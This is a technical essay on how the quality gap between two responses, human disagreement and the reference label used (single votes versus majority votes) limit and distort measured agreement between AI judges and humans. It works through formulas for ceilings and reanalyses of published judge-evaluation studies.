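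*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) provides a simple model of how a scorer's errors affect pairs with different quality gaps. Suppose the true quality of a response is a whole number, and the scorer's output rises by a fixed amount for each step in quality, plus some error. If the error on every response is smaller than half that amount, the errors can't reverse the order of two responses even one step apart, so accuracy stays at 100% down to the smallest real gap.

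Larger errors do produce one. Let the error on each response be uniformly distributed over a range $w$ steps wide, centred on zero. For two responses $g$ steps apart, with $g$ no larger than $w$, the scorer picks the wrong one with probability

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{(w - g)^2}{2w^2}$$

With $w = 3$, accuracy is 100% for responses three steps apart, 94% for two steps and 78% for one. As the gap approaches zero, accuracy approaches 50%. In this example, all raters agree on the true quality, and the scorer's error is equally large on easy and hard pairs. Accuracy falls because the same error reverses a small difference more easily than a large one.

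The accurate scorer in the first example still nearly always gives different scores to responses of exactly equal quality. Researchers could count small score differences as ties. If they ignore any difference below half a step and the scorer's errors are uniform, *Discretizing Reward Models* implies that the scorer will still separate equally good responses 25% of the time. By the same arithmetic, it will fail to separate responses that are truly one step apart 12.5% of the time. Raising the threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

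Frick and colleagues tested prompted judges against a program that checked answers. They took questions from five existing benchmarks, generated 32 responses to each question with the same model, and had the program mark every response right or wrong. They then showed each judge pairs with one right and one wrong response, in random order. Guessing would score 50%. These are the rates at which three judges picked the right response:

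| Judge | Mathematics (MATH) | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Programming (MBPP-Plus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 86% | 81% | 63% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 71% | 57% | 56% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73% | 73% | 56% | 56% | 58% |

The gold difference is the same in every pair, because one response is right and the other is wrong. But Claude's accuracy ranges from 54% to 86%, so the gold difference poorly predicts how hard a pair is for the judge. A program with one faulty line can look almost identical to a working one, and a judge that only reads the code may miss the fault. Claude's accuracy on the mathematics pairs also fell to 63% with a different judging prompt.

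These pairs also show that win rates can miss differences in quality between individual responses. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, so the win-rate difference is zero, yet Claude could usually tell the right mathematical answer from the wrong one.

The rates are old, and newer judges would probably do better, since the best of the 2026 models reached 96% on JudgeBench, which also has objectively correct labels. The program's marks also measure quality only approximately, because a response that reaches the right multiple-choice answer by luck counts as right even if its reasoning is nonsense. Frick and colleagues tried to limit this by discarding most questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's responses were right.

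*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) comes closer to varying the gap for prompted judges. In it, language models compared pairs of text passages to which human assessors had given different grades for relevance to a search query. The judges called more ties as the grades became harder to tell apart, for example with passages from the "best" and "acceptable" groups. They were usually right when they named a winner. Excluding ties, Qwen was 93% accurate on one of the two test collections, and even the weakest judge exceeded 85%.

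In that study, the judges' difficulty with close pairs therefore showed up mainly as extra ties, so a study that dropped ties would miss much of it. The judges were also almost equally confident in their right and wrong verdicts, whereas in *ReFigBench* a wider score margin went with much higher agreement. People assigned the relevance grades, so errors in those grades may account for some of the judges' apparent mistakes. A gold reward would rule out such errors because it is correct by definition.

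These studies show that judges make errors that humans can't have caused. But none of them sorts a prompted judge's verdicts by the size of the gold-reward difference, so they don't show how steeply accuracy would fall as that difference shrinks.

### Similar responses and hard prompts

Frick and colleagues also report results for subsets of their Chatbot Arena votes, including one labeled "similar response". The paired responses in this subset could still differ greatly in quality, even if they resemble each other. For example, two solutions to an equation may match word for word until the last line, where only one gives the correct answer.

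The table shows how often four judges agreed with the human vote in several of these subsets, with human ties excluded.

| Judge | English prompts | Similar responses | Hard prompts | Easy prompts | Shorter response won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 67.2% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 52.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.4% | 67.1% | 69.3% | 67.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.4% | 66.3% | 66.6% | 67.5% | 50.1% |
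| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.8% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 67.1% | 59.9% |

All four judges agreed with humans about as often on responses labeled similar as on English prompts in general, with differences of less than one point. If most of these pairs were close in quality, we would expect a clear drop in agreement, as there is when researchers sort pairs by stated preference or by the judge's scores. The label evidently does not isolate pairs of nearly equal quality, or at least not pairs that are harder than usual for these judges.

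Prompt difficulty is also an unreliable substitute for the quality gap. GPT-4o did equally well on hard and easy prompts, and Claude did slightly better on the hard ones. The better response may be easier to identify when one model solves a hard question and the other fails than when two strong models both answer an easy question well.

Agreement fell sharply on pairs where the human had preferred the shorter response. GPT-4o and Claude matched these votes only slightly more often than chance, about 14 to 15 points below their rates on English prompts. A preference for longer responses among the judges could cause this drop even when the quality gap is large. The subset may also contain a disproportionate number of careless votes, because Frick and colleagues chose its pairs based on how the humans voted.

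## How often could a perfect judge agree with humans on a close pair?

A perfect judge would still disagree with many human votes on close pairs, because people disagree with each other. If 55% of people prefer one response and 45% prefer the other, any verdict contradicts at least 45% of them. The human ceiling is the highest rate at which any judge could agree with individual human votes, and on a given pair it depends only on how people split.

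Let $p$ be the vote share, the fraction of the human population that would prefer the first response. A judge that picks the first response agrees with a randomly chosen human with probability $p$, and a judge that picks the second agrees with probability $1-p$. A judge therefore does best by picking the majority choice, the response that more people prefer. If $d = |p - 1/2|$ is the distance from an even split, then

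$$\text{human ceiling} = \max(p,\, 1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + d$$

Two randomly chosen humans agree when both prefer the first response or both prefer the second, so

$$\text{human-human agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2d^2$$

| Vote share $p$ | Human ceiling | Human-human agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 0.55 | 55% | 50.5% | 4.5 points |
| 0.60 | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
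| 0.75 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 0.90 | 90% | 82% | 8 points |

Human-human agreement depends on the square of $d$, so as $d$ shrinks, it gets close to 50% well before the ceiling does. When people split 60 to 40, two of them agree 52% of the time, barely more than chance.

When people split 75 to 25, a judge that sides with the majority agrees with them 75% of the time, 12.5 points more often than they agree with each other. Any person who voted with the majority would get the same score. The judge can therefore have this lead without better judgement than any one human's, as in Zheng and colleagues' example of votes for A, A and B.

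Researchers who study image quality used these formulas before AI judges existed. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), people looked at a small image and two distorted copies and chose the copy closer to the original. Five people judged each test example. On a 4–1 split, a program that picks the copy most people chose scores 80%, while a human scores 68% on average.

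A model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, contrary to a common claim. Richie, Grover and Tsui showed this in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022) by simulating two annotators who labelled items yes or no with some randomness, then training a simple model on 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the model's kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16. Because both annotators followed the same rule, they could also be one person labelling everything twice, so a model can also agree with a person more often than that person agrees with themselves.

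The model often kept its lead when Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds for saying yes or made them more consistent. It lost the lead in some runs where the annotators relied heavily on information that the model lacked.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, set a stricter test for calling a model better than people. They assume that every item has a true label, which nobody observes, and that annotators tend to be right on the same items. With many annotators, their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of the rate at which they agree with each other. A model's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the human labels if it is more likely to correct a wrong human label than to repeat it. Humans agreed with each other 81% of the time on MT-Bench, so their average accuracy could be as high as 90%. GPT-4 agreed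 with them 85% of the time, which is below 90%, so it would not pass the test. A judge that shared people's mistakes would not meet the condition about correcting wrong labels, and there may be no true label where preferences are a matter of taste.

### From the quality gap to the vote share

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, links the vote share to the quality gap. If $g$ is the first response's score minus the second's, then

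$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

As the gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.2, the vote share falls from 90% to 55%, and so does a perfect judge's agreement with individual humans. This 35-point fall involves no judge error, yet it is nearly as large as the 40-point fall in *ReFigBench*.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions about raters that produce this curve. Each response has a fixed score. Each rater adds a personal bias to each score and always picks the response with the higher total. Across raters, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails. A normal distribution with the same spread would change the curve only slightly, giving vote shares of 0.54 and 0.89 at gaps of 0.2 and 2.2.

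In the model, the gap is relative to how much raters' biases vary. If the biases varied twice as much, the same two responses would be 1.1 apart instead of 2.2, and the vote share would drop from 0.90 to 0.75. At a gap of zero, a perfect judge can agree with at most 50% of votes, however strongly individual raters feel.

The ceiling formula holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. For example, most people might prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores could reproduce those votes, but each pair would still have a vote share and therefore a ceiling.

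### Adding judge error

Real judges sometimes pick the response that fewer people prefer. Let $a$ be the probability that a judge picks the majority choice. Its agreement rate with a random human is then

$$A = a\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + d\right) + (1-a)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - d\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a - 1)\,d$$

*A Loss Function for Generative Neural Networks Based on Watson's Perceptual Model* (2020) uses a formula of the same form to score measures of image similarity. A judge that chooses at random has $a = 1/2$ and agrees with 50% of votes on every pair. A judge with $a = 0.8$ agrees with 74% of votes at $p = 0.9$ and 53% at $p = 0.55$. Its agreement falls by 21 points even though it picks the majority choice equally often on both kinds of pair.

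To recover $a$ from a measured agreement rate, we can rearrange the equation:

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A - 1/2}{2d}$$

On close pairs, $d$ is small, and dividing by it magnifies any error in $A$. An error of 2 points in measured agreement becomes an error of 2.5 points in $a$ at $p = 0.9$, and 20 points at $p = 0.55$. Measuring an agreement rate near 50% to within 2 points takes about 2,400 votes at 95% confidence. Estimating $a$ to within 5 points at $p = 0.55$ would take about 38,000 votes.

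Existing studies have far fewer votes on close pairs. In *ReFigBench*, the judge agreed with 46.7% of the 306 votes on slides it had scored less than two points apart, with a sampling error of almost 6 points either way. If people split 55 to 45 on those slides, the judge could have picked the majority choice anywhere from 0% to about 73% of the time.

Errors in the estimated vote share $p$ also matter. If a judge agrees with 54% of votes on a group of close pairs, the equation implies that it picks the majority choice 90% of the time when $p$ is 0.55, but 79% of the time when $p$ is 0.57. An estimate of 0.53 would give 117%, which is impossible. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, treats a model that scores clearly above its ceiling as evidence of a mistake. The ceiling may be too low, the model may have had access to the test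 labels, or the two numbers may come from different scoring rules.

When a group contains pairs with different splits, the equation gives an average of $a$ weighted by $d$. A pair that splits people 90 to 10 counts eight times as much as one that splits them 55 to 45, so a few clear pairs in a group labelled "close" could largely determine the estimate.

### The ceiling for a whole dataset

Computing the ceiling pair by pair requires the vote share of every pair, and most datasets have too few votes for that. Human-human agreement is easier to measure, because two votes on each of many pairs are enough. Let $H$ be human-human agreement and $C$ the human ceiling, both averaged over the same pairs. Then

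$$H \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{H - 1/2}{2}}$$

The lower limit holds because $d$ is at most 1/2, so $2d^2$ is at most $d$. The upper limit holds because the average of $d^2$ is at least the square of the average $d$. This upper limit is equivalent to a bound that Cover and Hart (1967) derived in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* for a program that copies the label of the most similar item it has seen. With enough data, the copied label behaves like a second person's vote on the same item.

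If human-human agreement is 81%, the average ceiling is between 81% and 89.4%. It is 81% if people are unanimous on 62% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 89.4% if they split 89.4 to 10.6 on every pair. GPT-4's 85% on MT-Bench is within this range, so we can't tell from these two averages alone whether GPT-4 had reached the ceiling. If human-human agreement on a group of close pairs is 52%, the ceiling is between 52% and 60%.

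The upper limit can also show that reported figures are inconsistent. In *ReFigBench*, if the 59.1% agreement between annotators is accurate, a perfect judge could agree with humans at most 71.3% of the time, slightly below the actual judge's 72.4%. But only 154 pairs had ratings from more than one annotator, so the true human-human rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 67%, and at 67% a perfect judge could reach up to 79%. The 59.1% may also count ties as a third verdict, in which case these formulas don't apply to it.

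### Too few votes make the ceiling look too high

Skipping the limits and using each pair's observed vote split as its vote share makes people look more united than they are when there are few votes. If people are evenly split on a pair, the true ceiling is 50%. But three votes must come out 3–0 or 2–1, so the larger side averages 75% of the votes. With five votes, it averages 69%.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) calculates ceilings this way for the 2018 image comparisons. For images from programs that sharpen blurred video, the highest possible score is 74.0% and human-human agreement is 66.1%. The agreement figure is too high because squaring the observed shares of five votes counts each vote as agreeing with itself, and these self-pairings make up a fifth of all pairings. Without them, human-human agreement is about 58%, and the ceiling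 is at most about 70%.

The 74.0% is the best possible score against those particular five votes per example, and a program could expect to reach it only if it had seen them. LPIPS, a trained image measure, scored 61.2% on the same images. That is about 13 points below 74.0%, but probably no more than about 8 points below the best score a program could expect without seeing the votes.

The answer also depends on how researchers correct for this bias. Inoshita studied a dataset of short texts with about 3.4 annotators each and labels grouped into seven emotion categories. The estimated share of labels that even a perfect classifier would miss ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. The choice of method could therefore determine whether a classifier looks close to its ceiling or well below it.

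### Scoring against a majority label

Many studies compare the judge with the majority vote of several raters instead of with one rater. This changes the target, because a small panel doesn't always find the majority choice of the whole population. Three raters find it when all three vote for it or when exactly two do, with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

for $p$ of at least 1/2. At $p = 0.6$ this is 64.8%. A perfect judge would therefore agree with the three-rater label 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for a single rater.

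| Vote share $p$ | Ceiling against one rater | Against a majority of three | Against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

A majority label helps least on the closest pairs. When 55% of people prefer one response ($p = 0.55$), even a panel of 101 raters would favor that response only about 84% of the time. A study that treats a three-rater majority label as the truth will count a perfect judge as wrong on 35% of the pairs that split people 60 to 40.

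In real data, a judge agrees more with the majority label of several people than with one person's label. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automated judge scored the same 168 images. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person, and 0.73 with the majority of the four. The average kappa between two people was 0.53. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar effect for language models that label texts. Replacing individual human labels with majority labels raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average, although the models' answers did not change.

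Comparing a judge's agreement with a majority label to the agreement between two individual humans is misleading. At $p = 0.6$, a perfect judge would agree with the majority of a three-person panel 64.8% of the time, while two humans would agree with each other 52% of the time. Almost 5 points of that gap would come from measuring the judge against a majority instead of an individual. Comparing the judge with members of the panel favors the humans, since each member's own vote helps decide the label. At the same $p$, a member agrees with the panel's majority 76% of the time, more than a perfect judge does. It is fairer to compare the judge with a person outside the panel, who agrees with the majority 53% of the time.

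### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that raters vote independently, that they all come from one stable population, and that nobody declares a tie.

Votes on a pair are independent if knowing one rater's vote doesn't help to predict another's. This fails if one company supplies all the raters for a pair and trains them to value the same things. Suppose 90% of company X's raters and 30% of company Y's would prefer the first response, and a pair is equally likely to go to either company. The overall vote share is 0.6, so a judge without information about which company has the pair can agree with at most 60% of votes. Two raters from the same company agree 70% of the time on average. Human-human agreement then exceeds the ceiling, and the lower limit on $C$ no longer holds. The majority vote of three raters from one company would also match the overall majority choice only 59.4%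 of the time, instead of 64.8% with independent votes.

The ceiling also holds only if the judge gives the same verdict for all raters. If half of people always prefer short answers and the other half always prefer long ones, the ceiling on a pair that differs only in length is 50%, but a judge that knew each person's taste could agree with everyone.

A vote share depends on who the raters are, and Inoshita defines it relative to their instructions, the context they see and the labels they can choose from. If 60% of experts but only 45% of crowd workers prefer a response, a judge that picks it will reach the experts' ceiling of 60% but agree with only 45% of the crowd. A ceiling computed from expert votes is therefore the wrong standard for a judge scored on crowd votes, and one computed from last year's raters may not apply to this year's.

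A rater who is tired or undecided may also vote differently on the same pair a day later. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that language researchers very rarely report how often raters agree with themselves. The formulas still describe single votes when raters are inconsistent, but the ceiling then partly reflects carelessness. If 90% of attentive people would prefer a response and a quarter of all votes are random clicks, the response gets 80% of the votes. The ceiling drops from 90% to 80%, and more careful raters would raise it again.

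When people can also call a tie, the ceiling on a perfect judge's agreement with them is the largest of three vote shares. If 40% of people prefer the first response, 35% prefer the second and 25% call a tie, a perfect judge agrees with 40% of votes, and two people agree with each other 34.5% of the time. If a study drops the human ties, the first response's share of the remaining votes, and therefore the ceiling, is 53.3%. If 40% of people call a tie and 30% prefer each response, a perfect judge calls a tie.

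A judge can exceed the ceiling for a full dataset if the study also drops the judge's ties. Suppose half the pairs split people 90 to 10 and half split them 55 to 45. The average ceiling is 72.5%, but a judge that calls a tie on every close pair and always picks the majority's choice on the others will agree with 90% of the remaining votes. Comparing GPT-4's 85% with a range based on 81% human-human agreement has this weakness, because the 85% excludes GPT-4's ties.

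## How often do humans agree with each other on the same pairs?

Agreement between humans also depends on the quality gap. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) turned human ratings of single arguments into quality scores, then compared the scores with people's choices between two arguments. The further apart the scores were, the more often people chose the higher-scoring argument. One test used only pairs that two scoring methods ranked in opposite orders, many of which were probably close in quality. The researchers discarded 27% of these pairs because agreement among the annotators was below 70%.

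But people can agree even when the quality gap is small. For *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, two graduate students each labelled 400 pairs, half meant to be equivalent and half with a graded difference in quality. They could call a tie. On the graded pairs, they also answered narrow questions, such as whether the final answers were equivalent and whether one response had more complete support. They disagreed on only one item, which a third annotator settled. Most preference studies ask a much broader question and let each rater decide what counts as better.

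An AI judge's agreement rate on close pairs is hard to interpret without the human rate on the same pairs. Both rates must also be calculated with the same rule for ties and against the same reference, either individual votes or a majority label. Several well-known comparisons fail one of these conditions.

### Humans and a judge on persuasive arguments

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison at different quality gaps. It tests a method for controlling how a language model builds an argument, with GPT-5-mini judging the results. To check the judge, the researchers recruited 288 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each person chose the better argument in each of 10 pairs from a pool of 50. The same Qwen model wrote all the arguments, which supported a ban on single-use plastics. The study collected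 about 58 votes per pair, far more than most preference datasets have.

Two people agreed 56.0% of the time, only 6 points above chance. GPT-5-mini matched the human majority on 72.0% of the pairs, or 36 of 50. The 16-point difference exaggerates the judge's lead because the judge was compared with a majority, while each person was compared with one other person.

We can estimate how often GPT-5-mini agreed with an individual person. When two people agree 56.0% of the time, a judge that always picked the majority choice would agree with at most 67% of individual votes. GPT-5-mini missed the majority choice on 28% of pairs. If those misses were equally likely on divisive and clear pairs, it agreed with at most about 58% of individual votes, barely above the 56% agreement between two people. If all the misses fell on evenly split pairs, its rate could be as high as 65%.

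The judge leads a typical participant somewhat more clearly when both are scored against the majority. The participant would side with the majority at most about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the judge. But with only 50 pairs, the judge's rate is uncertain by about 12 points either way.

### The alternative annotator test

Bamberger and colleagues also used the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025 for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person's answers and the judge's with everyone else's. If 60% of the others chose the first argument, a person who chose it has an alignment of 60% on that pair, and a judge that chose the second has 40%. The advantage probability is the share of these comparisons in which the judge's alignment is at least as high as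 the person's. For GPT-5-mini, it was 0.841.

That number sounds high partly because draws count in the judge's favour. Whenever the judge and the person choose the same argument, their alignment is equal and the judge gets credit. Let $a$ be the probability that the judge picks the majority choice, and let $d$ be the distance between the vote share and an even split. A judge that picks the majority choice always does at least as well as the person. A judge that picks the other argument does so only if the person picked it too, which happens with probability $1/2 - d$. With many votes per pair, the advantage probability is therefore

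$$a + (1-a)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - d\right)$$

A judge that flips a coin has $a = 1/2$ and scores $3/4 - d/2$. A second human picks the majority choice with probability $1/2 + d$ and scores $3/4 + d^2$. Human-human agreement of 56.0% means that $d^2$ averages 0.03, which gives these values:

| Rater | Advantage probability |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| Another human | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.84 |
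| Judge that always picks the majority choice | 1.00 |

GPT-5-mini's lead over another human is therefore about 0.06, much smaller than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest. The formula also fits the judge's other result. If GPT-5-mini picked the majority choice on 72% of pairs, an advantage probability of 0.841 implies that people split about 57 to 43, on average, on the pairs it missed. Most of its misses would then be on pairs with a small majority.

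Bamberger and colleagues also grouped the pairs by quality gap. The last column applies the same arithmetic to the human-human rate in each group.

| Quality gap | Human-human agreement | GPT-5-mini's advantage probability | Expected for another human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 58.4% | 0.860 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 51.5% | 0.834 | 0.76 |
| Large | 58.3% | 0.823 | 0.79 |

GPT-5-mini does about as well on small gaps as on large ones, and slightly better than another human would in every group. But the researchers calculated the gaps from Bradley-Terry scores based on GPT-5-mini's own earlier comparisons of the arguments, so the result may not show that the judge does as well as people when two arguments are close in quality.

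People agreed with each other as often on pairs with small gaps as on pairs with large ones. Even the higher of the two agreement rates is what would result if people split about 70 to 30 on every pair. The grouping doesn't separate pairs that people find close from pairs they find clear, so it can't show whether the judge does worse on the close ones. If the groups are equal in size, each has only about 17 pairs.

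The judges' score gaps matched human perception better in *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in text-only language models. Two people compared the same 350 pairs of images and could call a tie. They tended to do so when two AI judges had given the images similar scores. The researchers take this as evidence that a small score difference reflected real visual similarity and not just noise.

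In the same study, the judges matched people more often when both people had chosen the same image. Excluding pairs to which the judge gave tied scores, one judge matched the shared choice on 82.4% of 74 pairs and the other on 76.7% of 60. Their agreement with individual annotators was 74.8% and 71.3%. Some increase is inevitable because two matching votes are more likely than a single vote to reflect the majority choice. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair, a judge that always picked the majority choice would match 75% of single votes and 90% of matching pairs of votes.

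### Does the judge in ReFigBench beat the human rate?

*ReFigBench* claims that its judge agrees with humans more often than humans agree with each other. The judge matched 72.4% of decisive human votes, while two annotators agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs they shared. The paper doesn't explain whether ties count in the 59.1%.

The 59.1% agreement rate between humans probably counts ties. It equals 91 agreements in 154 pairs, which suggests that every shared pair was included. A percentage based on a different number of comparisons would match a whole number out of 154 only about 15% of the time. Ties made up 30% of all annotations, so dropping them would normally have left far fewer than 154 comparisons. Counting ties would also explain why the judge's 72.4% is slightly above the highest rate a perfect judge could reach given 59.1% agreement between humans.

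| Raters compared | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and annotator | 51% to 53% | 72.4% |
| Two annotators | 59.1%, if ties count | Not reported |

On this reading, the judge's agreement with humans is 6 to 8 points below human-human agreement instead of 13 points above it. Human-human agreement is also higher after correcting for chance. The judge's kappa with the annotators was between 0.25 and 0.28, while two annotators who agreed 59.1% of the time, called ties 30% of the time and otherwise favoured each side equally would have a kappa of about 0.38. However, the human-human rate is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so the judge could agree with the annotators as often as they agree with each other.

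Agreement was still only 50.9% when score differences of up to five points were treated as ties to allow for a judge that only gives scores. This threshold turns at least 30% of the decisive comparisons into judge ties, which is about the rate at which humans called ties, but the judge and the annotators often called them on different pairs.

The missing entry in the table could settle the claim. Suppose each annotator called a tie on 30% of the shared pairs. If both called a tie on the same 15% of pairs, they must have agreed on about 80% of the pairs where both chose a winner, and the judge's 72.4% would be lower than human agreement. If both called a tie on the same 20%, they agreed on only 65% of the pairs where both chose a winner, and the judge's figure would be higher. The researchers plan to release the annotations, which should allow the real figure to be calculated.

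That figure still wouldn't show how human agreement changes with the quality gap. The judge's agreement with annotators fell by 40 points between its widest and narrowest score margins, but the researchers don't report how often humans agreed with each other at each margin. With only 154 shared pairs divided among four groups, those rates would be too imprecise to show much anyway.

### What the MT-Bench comparison leaves out

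GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans on MT-Bench falls within the 81% to 89% range for a perfect judge, but Zheng and colleagues calculate a higher upper limit by comparing each human vote with the majority vote on the same pair. Excluding ties, individual humans agreed with the majority 90% of the time on the first turn and 91% on the second.

These rates overstate what a judge could achieve because each person's own vote helps form the majority. The vote counts suggest that most pairs with repeated votes had only two or three. When two people disagree, Zheng and colleagues count each as half in agreement with the majority. With two or three decisive votes per pair, the result is always halfway between human-human agreement and 100%. This turns 81% into 90.5% and 82% into 91%, almost exactly the published figures. People who voted at random would score 75% by this method, although no judge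 could agree with more than half of their votes.

GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 85% of the time, the same rate as with individuals. Agreement is normally higher with a majority label, but on the first turn, 1,343 human votes covered only 821 response pairs, so most of the majority labels were probably a single person's vote.

The 85% and the 81% also cover different pairs, because only GPT-4's figure drops verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. People voted on a pair in only one order, so a vote that would have changed in the other order still counts in the human-human rate. Dropping order-dependent verdicts removes mainly close pairs. In a separate test on 80 questions, GPT-4's verdict depended on the order in about a third of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, but in only about 1% of those between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

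Dropping ties and inconsistent verdicts removes 36% of the first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a human, and dropping ties removes 34% of those between two humans, so GPT-4 did not gain simply by skipping more pairs. The difference lies in how pairs get excluded. Swapping the order of the responses automatically reveals when GPT-4 is uncertain, whereas an uncertain person had to press a tie button that the instructions discouraged. With ties counted, GPT-4's rate of agreement with humans is close to the human-human rate on both turns, so the safest conclusion is that GPT-4 and the labellers were about equally good at predicting another labeller's vote.

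The choice of raters also affects the comparison. Some of the researchers voted on MT-Bench pairs themselves, and GPT-4 agreed with 92% of their decisive first-turn votes, 7 points higher than with the labellers. Researchers agreed with each other 87% of the time, but that figure comes from only 31 comparisons. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with researchers 69% of the time, the same rate at which they agreed with each other.

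### When people reconsider their votes

Some of a judge's disagreement with humans may be human error. The MT-Bench study provides a rough test, because labellers who disagreed with GPT-4 saw its explanation and could reconsider. They called the explanation reasonable but kept their vote in about 41% of cases, called it reasonable and wanted to change their vote in 34%, and called it wrong in 25%.

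One screenshot of the voting page shows a disagreement that looks like a human mistake. A user had asked for four headlines about a bio-energy discovery, with careful treatment of its ethical dilemmas. GPT-4 preferred the response whose headlines raised ethical questions and pointed out that the other response ignored them. The labeller could check this by reading eight short headlines, so anyone who changed their vote here was probably correcting an oversight.

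GPT-4, however, had no stable preference between the two lists of Japanese business etiquette, and its verdicts on them contradicted each other. A labeller might have switched to GPT-4's choice after reading one explanation, then switched back after reading the other. Either change would have been the result of persuasion.

The labellers earned $20 for judging 20 questions, which the researchers equate to about $35 an hour. At that rate, they spent less than two minutes on each question, including its follow-up and four responses. That is fast enough to miss things, so an explanation that pointed to a specific omission could easily have been useful.

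Even if every labeller who switched to GPT-4's choice was correcting a mistake, human error would not explain most of the disagreement. GPT-4 and humans disagreed on 15% of decisive comparisons. If 34% of the labellers who disagreed had switched, agreement would have risen from 85% to about 90%. If they all switched because they were persuaded, rather than because they had made a mistake, the agreement rate should stay at 85%.

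A control group could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could show some labellers an equally fluent argument for the response that GPT-4 rejected, and ask others to vote again without any argument. If a third of each group changed their votes, the 34% would mainly show that the votes were easy to change. Zheng and colleagues had no such control. They also never challenged labellers who agreed with GPT-4, so they could not find mistakes that the labeller and GPT-4 shared.

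A second vote without any argument would also show how often people repeat their own verdict on a close pair, which studies rarely report. The 56% agreement on plastics arguments could mean that everyone was close to guessing, in which case a person shown the same pair again would repeat their choice only about 56% of the time. It could also mean that people had firm but opposing tastes, in which case they would nearly always repeat their choice. Clearer instructions or more careful reading would probably raise human agreement more if people were close to guessing.

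### Comparing judges and humans with the same reference

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, show how much an unequal reference can distort a comparison with humans. They used 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored every answer. The raters scored single answers, so the study measures agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

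One criterion, task quality, concerned requirements that raters could verify. The researchers treat the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, as subjective. These are the average correlations between individual raters:

| Criterion | Two humans | Judge and human | Judge-human as a share of human-human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
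| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

On every criterion, the judges agree with humans less than humans agree with each other. When Mukherjee and colleagues compare each judge with the average of the three human scores, the correlation on task quality rises from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two humans. This increase comes entirely from averaging, which cancels some of the individual raters' errors and makes the human score easier to match, so it doesn't show that the judges are better than people.

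The researchers therefore hold out one person and compare both that person and the judge with the average of the other two people. They report the results as angles, where a smaller angle means a higher correlation. On task quality, the average judge is 60.7° from the human average and the held-out person is 56.4° from it, a gap of about 4°. The gap is about 11° on linguistic acceptability and 9° on hallucinations. The best single judge is closer than the held-out person on task quality, but no judge is closer on either subjective criterion.

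Humans also agree with each other less on the subjective criteria, but this accounts for only part of the judges' lower correlations. Suppose that human raters share a common view of quality and that each adds independent errors of similar size. Then

$$r_{JH} = r_{JC}\sqrt{r_{HH}}$$

where $r_{JH}$ is the correlation between a judge and one human, $r_{HH}$ is the correlation between two humans, and $r_{JC}$ is the judge's correlation with the common view. If the judges followed that common view equally well on every criterion, their correlation with a human would fall from 0.418 on task quality to about 0.36 on linguistic acceptability. It actually falls to 0.207. Human disagreement therefore explains about a quarter of the drop, and a similar calculation for hallucinations gives a little under a third.

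The rest of the drop reflects a weaker match between the judges and the humans' shared view. The estimate of $r_{JC}$ falls from 0.61 on task quality to 0.35 on linguistic acceptability and 0.40 on hallucinations. These figures compare types of criteria, not large and small quality gaps, so they don't directly measure agreement on close pairs. But they show that agreement can fall by much more than human disagreement alone would cause.

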